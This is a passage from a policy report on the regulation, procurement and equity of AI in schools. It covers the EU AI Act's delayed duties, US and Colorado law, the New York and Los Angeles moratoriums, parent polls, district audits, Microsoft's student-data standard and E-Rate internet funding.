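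Developers of high-risk systems must check their training data for bias, document how the system works, test its accuracy and make sure a person can overrule it. In education, developers certify their own compliance without outside inspection. A school must follow the developer's instructions, have trained staff oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell students when it helps make decisions about them. Public schools must also assess the risks to students' rights before first using it. National authorities can fine violators up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but each country decides whether its public bodies, including state schools, can face fines.

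None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the date to December 2, 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists education among the delayed uses. The preamble to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards that would show developers how to comply. The explanation is reasonable, but the delay leaves students without the protections for another 16 months.

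The wait could be longer for software that schools already use. The 2024 text exempts systems that are on the market before the start date unless their developers significantly redesign them, and it gives public authorities until August 2030 to make theirs comply. In the meantime, students depend mainly on EU data-protection law, which restricts important decisions that software makes alone. A school can usually avoid that restriction by having a teacher make the final decision.

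Since February 2, 2025, the Act has banned the use in schools of AI that infers students' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Exam software may still track where students look if it doesn't infer their emotions, and the ban doesn't cover software that infers emotions from what students write. A webcam monitor that often fails to detect dark-skinned students' faces also remains legal, though it will have to meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

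The July amendment to the Act also changed two rules that matter for fairness. One originally required every organization that uses AI, including schools, to ensure that its staff understood it well enough. Organizations now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on small organizations, but teachers in small schools are also the least likely to get training unless the law requires it.

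The other change should make bias easier to find. Data-protection law tightly restricts the use of data such as ethnicity, and the original Act made an exception only for developers testing high-risk systems for bias. The amendment extends the exception, under strict safeguards, to organizations that use these systems. A university could therefore compare its proctoring software's false alarms across ethnic groups if it had no other way to test for bias.

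### American civil-rights and privacy law

The United States has no federal law on AI in education, but older civil rights laws apply to schools' use of software as they do to teachers' conduct. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in any school that takes federal money. Title IX of the Education Amendments of 1972 forbids sex discrimination in those schools. Neither law forbids discrimination against students for being poor.

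Discrimination is difficult to prove. Federal rules under Title VI long covered disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination, so a student whose university used proctoring software that flagged Black students far more often could complain without proving intent. But in 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals could not sue under those rules, which left enforcement to federal agencies. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop prioritizing disparate-impact cases, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own Title VI disparate-impact rules.

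A student can still sue over intentional discrimination, but intent is hard to show when a model has learned its bias from old records. The case might be easier if the school's software gave a chatbot each student's race and the chatbot then criticized Black students' arguments less, as the models did in Tan and colleagues' experiment. Even then, the student would have to know that the chatbot had been given their race and link the school to the different treatment.

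Disability law gives students more legal options. Under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act, a school must make reasonable changes for a disabled student, regardless of how its software treats other students. A student whose tic triggers exam-monitoring software can ask for a human supervisor. Families can sue, and in 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected some courts' requirement that students prove the school acted in bad faith or with gross misjudgment. However, families have to know what to ask for, and lawsuits cost money.

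The main student-privacy law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), lets parents see their child's school records and ask for corrections. It also limits what a school can share with a software company. Parents can't sue under it, and the Education Department's main penalty, cutting off a school's federal money, is so drastic that the threat is hardly credible. Another law requires companies to get consent before collecting personal data online from children under 13, and the Federal Trade Commission can fine them if they don't. Neither law requires anyone to test whether a product, such as one that marks essays, works equally well for different groups of students.

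The Education Department has mostly given advice. In November 2024, its civil-rights office published examples of AI use that it might investigate, including a detector that wrongly flagged English learners more often than native speakers. Under the next administration, the department told schools in a July 2025 letter that they could spend federal grants on AI tutoring, teaching materials and college advising if they followed existing law, and encouraged them to keep teachers in charge. In a summer 2026 letter, it distinguished classroom technology from recreational screen time but left policy on both to states and districts, K-12 Dive reports. Neither letter requires schools to check for bias.

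### Colorado weakens its law

A much tougher Colorado law, passed in 2024, would have required organizations that used AI in important decisions, including those about education, to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law, and a federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026, two months before it was due to start, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) reports that a December 2025 White House executive order criticized Colorado by name and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

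On May 14, 2026, the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The xAI lawsuit could still delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law covers software that materially influences decisions about access to education, among other things. It is written for anyone "doing business in Colorado," but its special provisions for institutions subject to FERPA suggest legislators expected it to cover public schools and universities.

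A Colorado university that uses software to predict applicants' success must tell them so, though a prominent public notice is enough. If it rejects an applicant partly because of her score, it must describe the software's role in plain language within 30 days and explain how she can learn more. She has a right to correct factual errors in her data, such as a wrong grade, but not the score itself. She can also ask for a review by a trained person who has the authority to change the decision and doesn't simply accept the software's output, but the university has to provide this only "to the extent commercially reasonable."

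These rights would help an applicant with a wrong grade in her file, but would do little for one whose data were accurate but whose score was too low because the model underestimated people like her. That error appears only when someone compares many applicants, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the new law drops the old requirement for impact assessments.

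Colorado's law also exempts "classroom personalization" and routine student support that doesn't materially influence an important decision. Adaptive tutors are therefore mostly exempt there, although they are high-risk under European rules. Each exercise a tutor assigns is a trivial decision. The European approach is still the better fit, because small errors can add up, as the simulations by Kamalov and colleagues showed.

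Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties, and violators usually get 60 days to fix the problem first. The Colorado General Assembly gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming that the work, which covers seven areas including housing, jobs and health care, would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. Students can still sue for discrimination under existing state law, and the court then divides the fault between the school and the developer.

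Other states have narrower rules. Starting on January 1, 2027, California will require large companies that use automated technology for decisions about education to give notice and, in many cases, a way to opt out. The rules apply to businesses, so they don't cover public schools. Ohio required every district to adopt an AI policy by July 2026, which gives teachers some guidance but doesn't guarantee a good policy. Illinois has barred its community colleges from using AI as the only source of instruction in a course. This is one of the few laws aimed directly at stopping schools from replacing teachers to save money, and it protects students who often have lower incomes than those at four-year universities.

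### Advice from England and UNESCO

England's Department for Education published safety standards for generative AI products in January 2025 and expanded them a year later. Under the standards, products should filter harmful content, alert staff to worrying use, protect pupils' data and work for a realistic range of users. The 2026 additions cover emotional dependence and products that do pupils' thinking for them, for instance by giving an answer before the pupil has tried the problem. In the trial in Turkey, this kind of help lowered later test scores, so the English standards cover a harm to learning that the American laws do not.

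The standards for generative AI are advice, and no regulator fines companies for ignoring them. The pressure on companies comes from schools that refuse to buy products that don't meet the standards. Schools, however, have a legal duty to protect children, and the official safeguarding guidance they must take into account refers them to the standards.

The binding English law on bias is the Equality Act 2010, which forbids rules that put pupils of one race, sex or religion at an unjustified disadvantage, even unintentionally. A pupil in England can go to court over unintentional bias, which an American student cannot do under Title VI. But as in the United States, poverty is not a protected characteristic.

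UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, published guidance on generative AI in 2023. It recommends a minimum age of 13 for using AI chatbots independently in school. It also advises governments to check systems for bias, support local languages and help people who lack internet access. Of the documents in this section, it comes closest to covering the whole digital divide. The guidance is not binding, and the governments with the most students offline often have the least money to act on it.

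### Bans in American schools

*America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that schools in New York and Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its release in late 2022 and had begun easing the bans by August 2023. The bans of 2026 have more organized support. In New York, parents and teachers rejected draft guidance from March that left most decisions about students' AI use to individual teachers. The schools chancellor admitted in June that the draft had "missed the mark."

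New York City's one-year moratorium on generative AI that students use themselves started with the 2026–27 school year and covers classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade. High schools get five supervised pilot programs for at most 50,000 students and two 45-minute lessons a year on AI and its risks, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The city bans companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, in every grade.

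Teachers in New York City may still use AI to plan lessons and translate, but not to grade work, decide whether to promote students or counsel a student in crisis. Hidalgo (2026) reports in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?* that the city had already dropped more than 38 classroom programs or had their AI features switched off. Exemptions exist for assistive technology, multilingual learners and some assessments.

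Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium hours after New York. It covers generative AI on district devices for all of the district's roughly 378,000 students. *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* (Walker, 2026) reports that school board candidates in Chicago were signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium. The Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech* (2026) gives local activists ready-made moratorium resolutions and contract language. The union, which represents 117,000 educators, wants to keep AI out of public education until people fully understand its dangers. It also says openly that it wants to protect its members' jobs.

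These bans bind schools and their staff, but a district's leaders can lift them at any time. They are also hard to enforce because companies now build AI into ordinary software. Google's Gemini, for example, can appear when a student runs a search on a school laptop. Los Angeles turned off the AI summaries in Google's search results, and Google then told districts that they would lose access to its search engine if they opted out of its AI features. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that in early December, 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate.

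Bans are even harder to enforce for homework, because a district can block a website on its own devices but not on a student's phone. Gould (2026), in *NYC students face AI ban in new school year*, notes that New York's teachers also have to make sure that students follow the rules on essays. Some teachers will probably use AI-text detectors, so a ban meant to protect children could lead to more false accusations. Bans on generative AI also don't cover older predictive software, so a district that forbids students from using chatbots can still score every one of them with an early-warning system.

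### What parents want

Two groups of pollsters seem to have found opposite opinions among American parents about banning AI, mostly because they asked different questions. The National Parents Union's *Where parents actually stand on AI* (2026) says that parents "don't want bans." But *Politically Divided Parents Find Common Ground in Concerns About AI in Schools* (Terry, 2026) reports that, in a poll for the Institute for Family Studies, most parents wanted schools to block students' use of AI completely.

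| Poll, 2026 | What parents supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| National Parents Union, May | No screen time for learning at school | 1% |
| National Parents Union, September | A ban on screen time for learning up to second grade | 11% |
| National Parents Union, May | Schools staying away from AI altogether | 1 in 8 |
| Institute for Family Studies, before the school year | Schools fully blocking students' use of AI | 56% |
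| National Parents Union, September | A ban on students using AI chatbots during the school day | 71% |
| National Parents Union, September | Schools teaching students to use AI tools effectively | 77% |

The very low figures that the National Parents Union presents first are about screens. A parent can want her child to do math exercises on a laptop and still want chatbots kept out of the classroom. When the organization asked about chatbots during the school day, support for a ban was higher than in the Institute for Family Studies poll.

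One in eight parents wanted schools to stay away from AI altogether, which is harder to reconcile with the 71% who supported the school-day ban. That wording could rule out lessons about AI and teachers' own use of it, so a parent who only wanted to stop students using chatbots would have reason to say no. Since 77% wanted schools to teach effective use, at least 48% must have supported both this teaching and the ban (71 + 77 − 100). These parents may want a teacher to demonstrate AI, or they may not have thought about how the two policies fit together. Pollsters could find out by describing New York's actual policy, including its exemptions, and asking parents whether they support it.

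### Would a ban narrow the gap?

The equity argument for a ban is that disadvantaged students have the most to lose from a bad rollout. Their schools are less likely to have trained teachers to use AI, the students are more likely to rely on a chatbot for most of their schoolwork, and their districts have the strongest financial reasons to replace staff with software. The Massachusetts Teachers Association argues that schools need money and teachers more than another tool. A ban stops a district from treating a chatbot licence as a substitute for these, though it doesn't provide them.

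Jean-Claude Brizard, who used to run the schools in Chicago and Rochester, New York, makes the opposite case. He told Education Week that middle- and upper-income parents will make sure their children learn to use AI, and "the poor kids in New York City will be the ones who will suffer." Marcinek (2026), in *We Can Limit AI Without Leaving Kids Unprepared*, supports much of New York's policy but also worries that schools will leave the teaching of AI to families, whose ability to teach it varies widely.

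Brizard is probably right about what happens at home, but that isn't enough to show that a ban widens the gap. Richer children would get better help with AI at home even if schools allowed it. If a ban doesn't change what students do at home, then

change in the gap = disadvantaged students' gain from AI at school − advantaged students' gain from AI at school

Suppose using AI at school would raise disadvantaged students' scores by 0.05 SD and advantaged students' scores by 0.02 SD. A ban would then widen the gap by 0.03 SD. If using AI would instead lower disadvantaged students' scores by 0.03 SD and leave advantaged students' scores unchanged, a ban would narrow the gap by 0.03 SD. Brizard's argument therefore depends on schools teaching AI well enough to make up for what poorer students miss at home. Some schools might, but most American students still get no such teaching.

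The trials with children young enough to be covered by New York's ban are inconclusive. Stronger students gained more in Sierra Leone, and the small gains in Tennessee may have come mostly from supervised practice, which New York schools could keep without the chatbot. Teachers could also explain to younger students how chatbots work and why they make mistakes without having the students use them, but the city has announced no such lessons below high school.

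A ban could harm students who rely on AI for access more than others. Janice Jackson, another former head of Chicago's schools, told Walker that sweeping bans could take useful tools away from disabled students and English learners. New York's exemptions largely address this problem if teachers know about them. Schools had only a week's notice before the school year, so some may have switched off all AI tools to be safe.

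New York plans to study the effects of its policy and publish recommendations for later years. The moratorium's effect on test scores will be hard to isolate because scores change for many reasons, and the moratorium began in every elementary and middle school at once, leaving no similar group of students in the city who kept using AI. The high school pilots would be easier to study. One lets students use the math program Edia for up to 20 minutes a week, or about 12 hours over a 36-week school year, slightly more practice than students got in the second year of the Tennessee trial. If the city chose the classes by lottery and tested everyone without AI at the end, it could supply some of the missing evidence on how AI affects richer and poorer students.

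## Audits, purchasing rules and public funding

New York City and Los Angeles plan to audit their education technology contracts during their one-year moratoriums, according to ABC News' *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026). A district can audit its contracts without a ban or a new law, because it can refuse to buy software that the seller won't let it test. Few districts seem to use that power to protect disadvantaged students.

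### What big-city districts check before they buy

Burch, Byon and colleagues (2026) at the University of Southern California provide the most detailed evidence. For *How Districts Can Align AI with Students' Civil Rights*, they combined purchase orders from thousands of American districts between 2018–19 and 2024–25 with a survey of leaders in 27 large urban districts.

| Practice | Share of the 27 districts |
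|---|---|
| At least four privacy and data protections in AI contracts | Over 80% |
| Equity or fairness named in the criteria for choosing a product | About 75% |
| Formal assessment of need before buying | About 70% |
| Protocol for assessing bias, finished or in development | About 50% |
| Formal way for teachers, students or families to comment on AI's effects on equity | Under 40% |
| Regular priority for high-need students | Under 20% |

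School districts check AI tools for privacy much more often than for fairness. A privacy clause protects a student's essay from strangers, but it doesn't prevent scoring software from marking the essay too low.

The true figures may be worse, because officials described their own districts, and when two from the same district disagreed, the researchers used the more generous answer. The 27 districts are about a third of the roughly 80 members of the Council of the Great City Schools. Even if they were a random sample, the true share reported as "about half" could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. The survey also left out small and rural districts, which have the fewest people to evaluate software. EdTrust, an education nonprofit, is holding focus groups in under-resourced communities to find out how schools there choose AI, according to *Equitable Implementation of AI in Schools* (Kriha,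 2026).

The purchase records show that districts serving mostly students of color contracted to spend more per student on AI than majority-white districts did. The records don't cover how much students used the software or which free tools they used, so they can't establish whether students in those districts gained more. The poorest districts in the survey were not consistently more careful about equity. Only one of the seven poorest scored in the upper half for equity practices, compared with four of the six next-poorest and five of the nine least poor. These groups are too small to show a reliable pattern.

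### Who owns the software

Private-equity firms own or back several of the largest sellers, including PowerSchool, GoGuardian, Securly, Frontline and HMH. These firms buy companies, try to raise profits quickly and usually resell them. Burch and colleagues argue that this approach encourages bundled, recurring contracts that are hard to leave. None of the highest-earning companies they examined had the strongest level of research evidence for its main product.

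A district that keeps its grades and attendance in one company's system cannot leave without moving years of records and retraining its staff. The company can then add an AI feature that looks like a routine update.

The study shows that these owners have a motive for lock-in, but not that their products treat students less fairly than other companies' products do. Google's ultimatum to districts over its search engine shows that lock-in doesn't require private equity. The Google Foundation funded the study, and Burch and colleagues don't name Google when they discuss ownership. The omission may be innocent, since no private-equity firm owns Google, but a study of lock-in in American schools should also cover their largest technology supplier.

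Burch and colleagues recommend that districts:

- treat AI for risk scores, placement, discipline and access to tutoring as an exception that needs a written justification and one named official who answers for it
- approve and renew these tools only if they meet measurable equity goals
- check at least once a year how results differ by race, income, disability and language
- sign contracts that let the district suspend a tool and review new AI features before they go live
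- decide which schools and students should get AI first, and why
- give teachers, students and families seats on the committee that reviews these tools

Some districts already follow some of these recommendations. Palm Beach County, for example, keeps AI out of standardized assessments. Burch and colleagues don't report whether such rules have made anything fairer, so the recommendations rest on reasoning about what goes wrong rather than on trials.

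### A tutoring contract, step by step

Suppose a district has 600 middle school students who are behind in math, half of them from low-income families. The district pays ten tutors $30,000 each, or $300,000 a year. A company offers an AI tutor for $50 per student, or $30,000 in total, and promises to save the district $270,000.

The district should first write down the need, which is for these students to catch up in math. Writing "we need an AI tutor" would rule out the alternatives too early. One alternative to consider is the same supervised practice on ordinary math software, since practice alone could explain the gains in the Tennessee trial. Staff should also try the task on a general-purpose chatbot. Burch and colleagues warn that some companies repackage what cheaper tools can already do, and that districts without experienced staff are more likely to overpay.

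Next, the district chooses its measures and a stopping rule before it has results to defend. It could decide to test all students without AI and to stop if low-income students with the AI tutor finish more than 0.05 standard deviations behind low-income students with human tutors. It then runs a year-long pilot, using a lottery to assign 200 students to human tutors, 200 to the AI tutor with supervision, and 200 to supervised practice without AI.

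Even a pilot of this size would often give the wrong answer. Each version would have only 100 low-income students. If earlier scores predict three-quarters of the variation in final scores, the standard error of the comparison is

√(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) = 0.07 SD

The stopping rule would then reject an AI tutor that was just as good as the human ones about one time in four. It would keep one that was 0.10 SD worse equally often. If ten similar districts ran the same pilot and pooled their results, both risks would fall to about 1%. (Real pilots would be less precise, because students in the same class affect each other's results.)

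The audit should also check who used the tutor, and whether it gave different help to students with identical answers but different backgrounds. The contract must require the company to supply the data for this. Burch and colleagues would treat a refusal as a failed check, and note that a district has little power to add such terms after it signs.

The district then publishes the results. One page showing use and test scores for each large group would be enough, with small groups combined to protect privacy.

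At renewal, the district can keep the AI tutor, use it differently or end the contract. Burch and colleagues suggest making renewal depend on agreed results. But a company can meet a target for average gains by concentrating on the students whose results are easiest to improve, so low-income students need a separate target. The right to end the contract is also of little use if the district has already dismissed its human tutors and cannot rehire them. Keeping them until the pilot ends avoids this problem but delays the savings by a year.

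If the district then switches to AI, its yearly costs might look like this.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Licenses for 600 students | $30,000 |
| Three aides to supervise practice | $90,000 |
| Three human tutors for the weakest students | $90,000 |
| Replacement devices | $10,000 |
| Training for 20 teachers, six hours each at $50 an hour | $6,000 |
| Tests without AI and a yearly audit | $14,000 |
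| Total | $240,000 |

The saving is $60,000, less than a quarter of what the company promised. Cutting the training and the audit would save only another $20,000. The aides and tutors cost $180,000, so a district that wants a large saving will be tempted to cut them. But the tutoring trials suggest that students need the supervision and that the weakest students need the tutors.

### Microsoft's terms for schools

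Most districts can't negotiate terms like these alone. In September 2026 Microsoft signed the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), a set of terms that any American district can request. The American Federation of Teachers, the country's second-largest teachers' union, created the academy with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Districts have been able to add the terms to their Microsoft contracts since November 1. Keierleber reports that Anthropic has since adopted the standard and that about two dozen of the country's roughly 13,000 districts have expressed interest in Microsoft's version.

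Microsoft may not use students' or teachers' data to train AI, except for narrow safety purposes, and may not offer chatbots that simulate friendship. It must report data breaches within 72 hours. Districts can control new features that collect more data, and can take their records to another company free of charge. A district that adopts the terms can sue if Microsoft breaks them.

On December 2, Microsoft published a guide that explains its school AI products to parents in plain language. Microsoft had promised the guide earlier, and the standard set a deadline of 90 days from September 7.

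The fairness terms are weaker than the privacy terms. Microsoft may release a tool that works materially worse for students of color, disabled students or English learners only if it discloses the problem and presents a plan to fix it. This rule leaves out low-income students, although the same part of the standard promises fairness regardless of economic background. Everyone on the same subscription must get the same features, but a richer district can still buy a better one.

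Within 12 months, Microsoft must also fund an independent, peer-reviewed study of how school AI performs for different groups. It may not choose the researchers or influence what they publish. The study could produce some of the missing evidence, but only the academy and the union can enforce the promise.

The agreement covers AI products designed mainly for education and excludes general-purpose office and search software, even when schools license it. It lasts two years unless both sides renew it, and Microsoft can leave with 60 days' notice, though terms already in a district's contract would probably still bind the company. Microsoft may use usage data to improve its products once it has removed identifying details. Sparks (2026) notes in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* that AI can often identify people from anonymized data by combining small clues, though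 nobody has tested this on student data.

Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for the city's moratorium, called the standard "a giant nothingburger" that did not address AI's effects on learning and well-being. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, accepts that the privacy terms matter. His criticisms, published in *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (Verghese, 2026), are that the deal binds only one company, leaves enforcement to schools that are in no position to do it, and avoids the question of whether students should use AI at all. He wants a five-year pause.

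Golin goes too far when he says there is no evidence that AI products teach children effectively, since the trial in Sierra Leone found gains among students in grades 7 and 8. He is more convincing when he worries that schools will take good privacy terms as a sign that they should use a product. The districts in the California survey already check privacy far more often than bias.

### When a person checks the software

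The standard requires products to allow "meaningful human review" of decisions about students. The academy will also teach educators not to let AI grade work without human review or make automatic decisions about discipline or placement. But a product can allow review even if nobody has time to do it properly, and people tend to trust what a computer recommends.

In an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, they chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. People also overlook things a computer doesn't flag. In a 1999 flight simulation, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students with a computer aid missed about 41% of the events it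 didn't report, while students without one missed about 3%. In the same way, a counselor with an early-warning list could overlook struggling students who aren't on it.

Reviewers don't always defer to software. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania whose risk software sometimes showed the wrong score because of a technical fault. The workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. They had the caller's account and the family's records, and they could override the software. None of these studies involved teachers, so the size of the effect in schools is uncertain.

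The Pennsylvania result suggests that reviewers need information the software doesn't supply. A teacher should read the essay and choose a mark before seeing the software's. A counselor should know how often the risk score is wrong for different groups, and should be able to talk to the student. Reviewers also need the authority to change the result. Most busy people will accept the software's result if accepting it takes one click and overruling it means filling in a form.

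Time is harder to provide because the software was bought to save it. Suppose a teacher has 120 essays and needs ten minutes to mark each, or 20 hours in total. Spending a minute approving each of the software's marks would save 18 hours but catch few mistakes. Marking every essay independently first would save nothing. If she marked a random 30 without seeing the software's marks and spent a minute on each of the others, she would need 6.5 hours. That would show her whether the software was generally too harsh, though she could still miss errors in the other 90 essays. A grade that decides whether a student passes is worth the full ten minutes.

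A district can also measure whether its reviewers are paying attention. If independent marking shows that 10% of the software's marks are wrong, reviewers who change only 1% of all marks are correcting at most a tenth of the errors.

### Shared audits, training and public tools

Burch and colleagues suggest that county offices or regional agencies do the checks for districts that lack the staff. Most of the cost of auditing a product is the same however many districts use the results. If an audit costs $60,000, plus $2,000 for each district's own data, a district acting alone would pay $62,000, while forty districts sharing the audit would pay $3,500 each. Sharing would reduce one of the disadvantages that Campos and Singleton found in small districts, and auditors could detect smaller gaps with the pooled data.

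A shared audit could still miss a local problem. A speech recognizer might work well on average across 40 districts but badly in the one where many children speak a Mayan language, so the audit should report results for each district. A mistake in the audit could also mislead all 40 districts. Burch and colleagues don't report results from any region that has tried shared audits, so a state could start with the two or three products that most affect students. If New York and Los Angeles published their audits, smaller districts could use some of the findings for free.

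Teacher training has more money behind it. The union's academy aims to train more than 400,000 teachers by 2030, according to K-12 Dive. Its $23 million is less than $60 per teacher, enough to pay for an hour or two of a teacher's time, so many will probably get a short course. The target is based on the number of teachers trained, not on what their students learn. AI companies have an interest in how teachers learn to use AI, though the union's president, Randi Weingarten, told Education Week that the companies had kept their promise not to influence the curriculum. A district with little money could have the first teachers it trains test products before anyone buys them.

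Governments can also provide tools. In England, the publicly funded Oak National Academy has offered teachers a free AI lesson planner, Aila, since 2024 and has published its code. A ministry could go further and run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. It could then keep the same version for a whole school year, so an audit done in September would still apply in June. Outside researchers could test the model without a seller's permission, and no company could withdraw it or raise its price. However, the ministry would have to pay for computers, security and support, and might end up with a less capable model. A public tool also needs the same trials as a commercial one, because its errors can do just as much harm.

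### Paying for internet access

E-Rate, a federal program nearly 30 years old, is the largest American subsidy for school internet access. It gives schools and libraries discounts on connections and internal networks, with larger discounts for poorer schools. It is the fifth-largest source of federal funding for schools, according to *Trump's support for AI in schools could be undercut* (Meltzer, 2026).

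Austan Goolsbee and Jonathan Guryan (2006) estimated that by 2000, E-Rate had given California's public schools about two-thirds more classrooms with internet connections than they would otherwise have had, but they found no measurable effect on test scores. The study predates online tutoring, and students need a connection to use an AI tutor, but the results are a reason not to treat internet access as evidence of learning.

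The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the program, has begun to cut it. In September 2025 the agency voted 2–1 to stop subsidizing Wi-Fi on school buses and mobile hotspots, which schools lend to students without internet at home. The FCC (2025) argued that the law did not allow it to fund bus Wi-Fi and that the money paid for unsupervised screen time. Schools had requested $42.6 million for hotspots and $15.3 million for bus Wi-Fi that year, K-12 Dive reports. The decision canceled those requests, according to AASA's *FCC Votes to End Biden-Era Wi-Fi Hot Spot Expansion* (2025).

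The requests came to only about 1% of E-Rate's annual spending cap, but the loss affects the students with the worst access. A school's own connection doesn't help a student who has to do homework on a phone with little data left.

A much larger cut is possible. In *Ensuring Children’s Safe Use of Screens and E-Rate-Funded Services* (2026), the FCC asked whether to narrow E-Rate now that most schools are connected, and how to limit children's screen time. Meltzer reports that the commission is considering ending the program or making schools limit screen time to qualify. Schools still have to pay for internet every month, so having connected them is a weak reason to stop helping them pay. The poorest schools would lose the largest discounts, while richer ones could more easily pay the full price. Neenan (2026) reports in *Pallone Joins Senate Dems in Opposition to E-Rate Cuts* that by mid-November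 the top Democrat on the House committee that oversees the FCC had joined Senate Democrats in opposing cuts.

The Digital Equity Act of 2021 set aside $2.75 billion for internet access and digital skills training, but the Trump administration halted the program in 2025. In July 2026, a federal court ruled that the administration could not simply end the act's competitive grants. The grants are due to resume without a provision on racial disparities, according to the American Library Association's *Federal court permits suit on Trump-halted Digital Equity Act to proceed* (2026).

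The lawsuit didn't cover the act's separate grants to states, which include $70 million for California. When a member of Congress asked what would happen to that money, the federal official in charge declined to answer because of the litigation, according to KFF Health News' *Rural Americans Wait After Judge Delivers Mixed Ruling on Digital Equity Dollars*.
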